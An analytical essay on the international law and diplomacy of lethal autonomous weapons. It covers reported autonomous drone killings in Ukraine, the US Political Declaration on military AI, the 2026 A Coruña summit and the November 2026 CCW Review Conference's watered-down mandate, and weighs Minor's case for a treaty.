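In May 2025 Minor wrote that the point at which newer autonomous weapons come into widespread and seriously harmful use "has not yet been reached". She was more worried about Israel's use of AI in Gaza to generate lists of targets for people to approve. Citing press reports, she said the system produced targets so fast that the people approving them had little chance of making a real legal decision. Because a person approved each strike, these were not autonomous weapons, but their use suggests that a treaty requiring only human approval would achieve little.

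Reports published in 2026 make autonomous killing less hypothetical. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut about two years earlier, probably the first deaths of this kind. A Ukrainian drone maker said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If the dates are right, the attack came before Minor's 2025 paper, but she relied on public information and the reports came out later. Ars Technica called the attack a one-time test, so it does not contradict her view that widespread use had not begun.

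Minor's proposed ban would cover a swarm of autonomous weapons that targets people, but existing law might cover it too. The ICRC argues that using such weapons in swarms, when they cannot recognise surrender or injury, may break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

The second case is harder for her. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and that forensic analysis found no link to a human operator. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. A ban on targeting people would not have applied, because the operators had chosen a type of object as the target. The ICRC's proposed limits would have prohibited the attack, because a petrol station is not military by nature and civilians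 were present. Minor's duties of control might also have prohibited it, depending on what the operators knew about the place and the drone.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz accepts that an attack like this could already violate the duty to verify targets, but his main complaint is about accountability. Some lawyers reply that operators remain responsible for whatever they launch and for the precautions they take. He answers that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while out of contact is unlikely to be prosecuted. Both sides can be right, since a state is responsible for its forces' violations even when no court can convict an individual.

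Minor made a similar complaint to the Lords, but the rules she proposed there include no criminal penalties and no liability for manufacturers, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants. Her duties of control could still help investigators, because it would be easier to prove that a commander had ignored a limit on area or time than to prove what the commander intended. This would require the treaty to define those limits more precisely than with the word "sufficiently".

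## 2023 to 2026: voluntary commitments, and a treaty without the major military powers

A government that accepts that the general rules need more detail but does not want a treaty can publicly declare how it will behave and invite others to do the same. The United States did this on 16 February 2023, when it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague.

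### What endorsing states promise

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (November 2023, archived by AGORA) contains ten measures. It says states should take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that they use military AI lawfully. Senior officials should oversee weapons and other systems whose failure would have serious consequences. People who use a system or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and not trust it too readily. States should test systems throughout their service life and have safeguards, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Endorsing states undertake to carry out these measures and to release "appropriate information" about how they do so.

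In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) stress that the Declaration creates no new obligations under international law. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped to develop the Declaration, and Jenks advises the US Army on the law of war. They add that its transparency measure concerns a state's own defence staff and does not require the state to let outsiders audit its systems. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration, and more joined within days.

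One argument for this approach is speed. The US gathered those endorsements in under nine months, while states in the CCW had discussed autonomous weapons for nine years without opening treaty negotiations. Another argument is that the text came from a military that builds and uses these systems. The Pentagon already required senior officials to review autonomous weapons, with some exceptions, before formal development and again before fielding. Other armed forces may find a standard based on existing practice easier to adopt, but the US was also promising some things it already did.

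The Declaration also extends beyond weapons to software that suggests targets for people to approve, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably leave out.

### Why Minor prefers law

In *Laws for LAWS*, which came out in the month of the declaration's launch, Minor addresses voluntary standards in general rather than the declaration itself. She calls international law the "strongest tool" for setting standards but says little there about why. The legal difference is that a state that breaks a treaty wrongs the other parties, who can demand that it stop, while a state that ignores a declaration has only broken a promise. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and a government that would never ratify one might still keep a voluntary promise to avoid embarrassment.

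Minor objects to using voluntary standards as a substitute for law on autonomous weapons, but not to political declarations in general. In the same paper, she praised more than 80 states for agreeing in 2022 to a declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas.

She also argued that standards will emerge whether or not anyone negotiates them. Customary law grows out of what states do and accept as legally required, and Minor wrote that without a treaty process, the few states that lead in technology and deployment would mostly determine how it develops. If several armies routinely launched munitions that searched for targets for 12 hours and nobody objected, a later commander could point to this as normal practice. A supporter of the Declaration could reply that if the practice of a few states will matter most, getting those states to promise something modest is more useful than writing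 strict rules without them.

The US argued in 2022 that agreeing guidelines or a declaration first would not prevent a treaty later. Minor answered that "the reverse is also true", and she is right that neither has to come first. She also expected a treaty to give states outside it a reference point for their own commitments. But this doesn't show that it is better to start with a treaty. That depends on whether voluntary commitments achieve anything, and by 2026 the evidence on this was poor.

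### What counts as responsible use

At a session of the Group of Governmental Experts in August 2024, the organisation Article 36 asked the Declaration's supporters what their criteria for "responsible use" were and whether current practice met them (*No reason to delay negotiations*, 2024). It wanted answers in the discussions on the Declaration and at a summit that South Korea was about to host.

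The question concerned military AI beyond autonomous weapons. In a general statement delivered by Minor the day before, the organisation had cited targeting tools in Gaza as a case where weaker human control and the treatment of people as data were already contributing to civilian harm.

An officer might have a minute to approve each name on a list that software has produced. The Declaration says the officer should exercise "appropriate care" and be trained not to over-trust the machine, but it sets no minimum time and does not say what evidence the officer must see. Two endorsing governments could therefore disagree completely about whether this was responsible. The treaty Minor wants would not settle the matter either, because it would not cover the officer's software. Article 36 accepted part of this, saying that states would need some further response if the voluntary forums could not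 deal with such tools.

Stop Killer Robots had been harsher from the start. Its *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked the commitments "among the weakest" any state had proposed in the UN discussions. The campaign criticised the US for offering no prohibitions and no limits on time, area or scale, and called this a step backwards from the working paper that the US and five allies had submitted in 2022. The Declaration does lack those prohibitions and limits. Calling it a step backwards is less fair, because it covers everything from weapons to payroll software, and its November text leaves discussions in other forums unaffected.

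### Washington changes course

The argument from participation looked strong in September 2024, when more than 60 countries, including the US, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at the South Korean summit on responsible military AI. It has looked much weaker since. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee approved a resolution on military AI and international security by 166 votes to 5, with the US and Russia among the opponents, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

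In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo on speeding up military AI. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes the memo's aim of "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers". The next summit on responsible military AI took place soon afterwards in A Coruña, Spain. According to BTW Media, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed its non-binding statement, which emphasised human control over AI systems, clear military command and thorough risk assessment. The US and China declined, and Hiebert reports that Israel and Russia did too.

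None of these decisions formally cancelled the American endorsement of the Declaration, but a government can stop keeping a non-binding promise without cancelling it. An official looking for bureaucratic barriers could easily decide that a senior-level review is one. The change supports Minor's view that voluntary standards are weak. It also makes her proposal harder to achieve, because a government that won't sign a non-binding statement is even less likely to ratify a treaty.

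### The case for going ahead without them

If the US and Russia stay out, a treaty might restrain only the states that were already fairly careful. This worry is common even among governments that want regulation. Minor notes that the Dutch government had a mandate to pursue international rules in 2022 but said they would be ineffective without "major military powers". After A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma". Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* explains this as the problem of accepting limits that a less conscientious enemy could exploit.

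Minor conceded in 2023 that some of the leading developers would not join any standard, binding or voluntary, but argued that a smaller group could still write rules that shape what everyone expects, as has happened with other weapons. States outside the treaty would insist that it did not bind them, but others would increasingly judge their conduct against it.

In *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, Minor (2024) urged the incoming Labour ministers to negotiate a treaty through the UN General Assembly "with those who are willing". The previous government had called a treaty "a threat to UK defence interests". Minor replied that such language damaged respect for international law, and that it was "self-evident" that dealing with the humanitarian concerns served the national interest, but this does little to address the fear of losing a war.

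Her better point in that briefing was that a lack of regulation risks a "race to the bottom". Something like this happened among American suppliers in February 2026. Hiebert says the AI company Anthropic refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or, until they were reliable enough, for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and made a deal with OpenAI the same day. One company's refusal could not set the standard for the Pentagon, though OpenAI did not abandon all limits. Its security chief said that keeping its models in the cloud would prevent anyone from building them directly into weapons.

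In *Code and Conflict*, Minor came closer to answering the military objection. She asked governments to consider whether weapons without adequate human control would serve their interests. If commanders can't predict what a munition will hit, they may lose little by giving it up. This argument works for unreliable weapons, but less well for a drone that has to finish its attack after the enemy has jammed its radio link. In that case, a strict rule could put a military at a serious disadvantage.

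She added that clear rules would reduce the risk of escalation, for instance when two sides run high-speed systems on different principles. But both sides would have to follow the rules, so NATO members could not use a treaty among themselves to predict how a Russian system would react.

Scrutiny has limits too. A photograph can show that a weapon is a landmine, but a drone can look the same whether a person or its software chose the target. Investigators may sometimes find out, as they appear to have done with the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Scrutiny also works only if the criticised government cares about the criticism. A Russian diplomat said in 2023 that human control was a priority for many delegations but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". In a September 2025 speech that Hiebert quotes, Hegseth promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality".

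In February 2026 Michael Horowitz, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, feared that multilateral negotiations on military AI would become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities", in a passage that Hiebert quotes. Rules written by states that do not field autonomous weapons may not fit how armies use them, and armies may ignore the rules.

Minor had partly anticipated this. She wrote in 2025 that a treaty would need wide support and should include as many states as possible that are pursuing autonomy themselves but see value in common standards. This condition is sensible, and it makes the treaty's prospects depend less on the United States and Russia than on countries such as France, Germany, Japan and the UK. Their participation would bring people with experience of the weapons into the negotiations, and without it Horowitz's warning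 would apply in full.

### What landmines show

Minor cites the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines as a precedent. CCW states tightened their rules on mines in 1996 without agreeing to a complete ban, and Canada then opened separate talks that produced the treaty in 1997. The US, Russia, China and India never joined. Minor uses the example only to show that a treaty made outside the CCW can inform the CCW's work without undermining it. She gives no evidence that the treaty changed the behaviour of states that did not join.

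In 2022 the US limited its own use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula, although no treaty required it to. The norm against these mines evidently had some influence on a major power that had never accepted it, but not enough to stop the US from supplying them to Ukraine two years later, when they looked useful in the war.

Members have also left the Mine Ban Treaty. When Minor wrote in May 2025, some states were considering withdrawal. She found this gravely concerning but suggested that it might be more about signalling than practical strategy, since the mines had minimal military value. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have since completed their withdrawals. This is serious evidence against a treaty without the major powers, because the members that felt most threatened by a state outside it were the ones that left. Autonomous weapons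 could put more strain on a treaty than mines did, because armies expect them to become more useful.

Most members have stayed in the landmine treaty, however, and those that left had to give six months' formal notice. Other governments therefore had time to object and knew which obligations were ending. A state can stop following a declaration without such notice. The withdrawals therefore weaken Minor's case for a treaty without Russia more than her case for binding law rather than voluntary promises.

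### The Review Conference of November 2026

CCW parties review the convention every five years. In December 2021, they did not start treaty negotiations and agreed only to keep talking, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). The next Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, after the Group of Governmental Experts adopted its report in September.

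Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, says that 50 states supporting a treaty called on 22 October for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol. Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Ireland, led the push for a one-year deadline. The conference's chair proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the US wanted a five-year mandate for a non-binding agreement, while the UK, Germany and France proposed negotiating an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

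France and Germany had also joined the October call, so their position was not entirely consistent. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's coverage, lists them with the UK, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that resisted a binding law. It also reports that China, Iran and some European and NATO states, including Ukraine, supported or were willing to accept a new protocol.

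Counts of the majority vary because people were counting different things:

| Date | States | Who counted | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 86 | Automated Decision Research, in Minor | States that had spoken in favour of a binding instrument |
| July 2024 | Almost 120 | Automated Decision Research, in Minor | States that had expressed support for one |
| May 2025 | Over 120 | Automated Decision Research, in Minor | States that supported negotiating one |
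| Early November 2026 | Over 70 | ICRC, in Bot Mutiny | States that supported starting negotiations |
| 21 November 2026 | Over 100 | The Guardian, in Bot Mutiny | States pushing for a new law |

The lower ICRC figure does not show that support had fallen, because a government can favour a treaty in principle without backing the start of negotiations at a particular meeting. But the difference matters for Minor's plan, which depends on governments taking part in negotiations.

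Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty. His *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) traces the draft mandate through the week. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening all its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. The old disagreement about whether existing law is enough also showed in the wording of the mandate. The drafts described the protocol as mainly clarifying or codifying existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

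Supporters then gave up one element after another. They accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding parts in place of a "protocol". At about two on Saturday morning, the text was still a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

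Løvold blames the US as well as Russia for weakening the text. According to Bot Mutiny, diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering in bad faith but said the American delegates had been looking for a consensus. Both accounts can be true, because the US did not want a binding result but was willing to agree on a process.

The parties now have until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the rules could be binding or optional, and that negotiators called the deal better than nothing. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Associated Press that the deal was a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty. The same report says Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

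In May 2025 Minor correctly predicted that the CCW would not agree a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. This was a safe prediction, because any one of the 128 parties could block such a mandate and the 2021 conference had already failed to agree one. In 2023 she had gone further, predicting that the CCW could produce no "meaningful" political or legal outcome for the foreseeable future. That prediction is harder to judge, because the new mandate to elaborate the instrument itself is a small advance on the old one, which was to formulate "a set of elements" of an instrument, but Russia can still block whatever text emerges.

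The states that want a treaty have not yet followed her advice to negotiate elsewhere. More than three years after she gave it, the governments pushing hardest still took their proposal to the CCW. One reason to leave the CCW is that many countries do not belong to it. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of several non-members. The General Assembly includes every UN member and can open negotiations by a vote, so Russia could not block negotiations there. France, Germany and the UK would then have to decide whether to take part.
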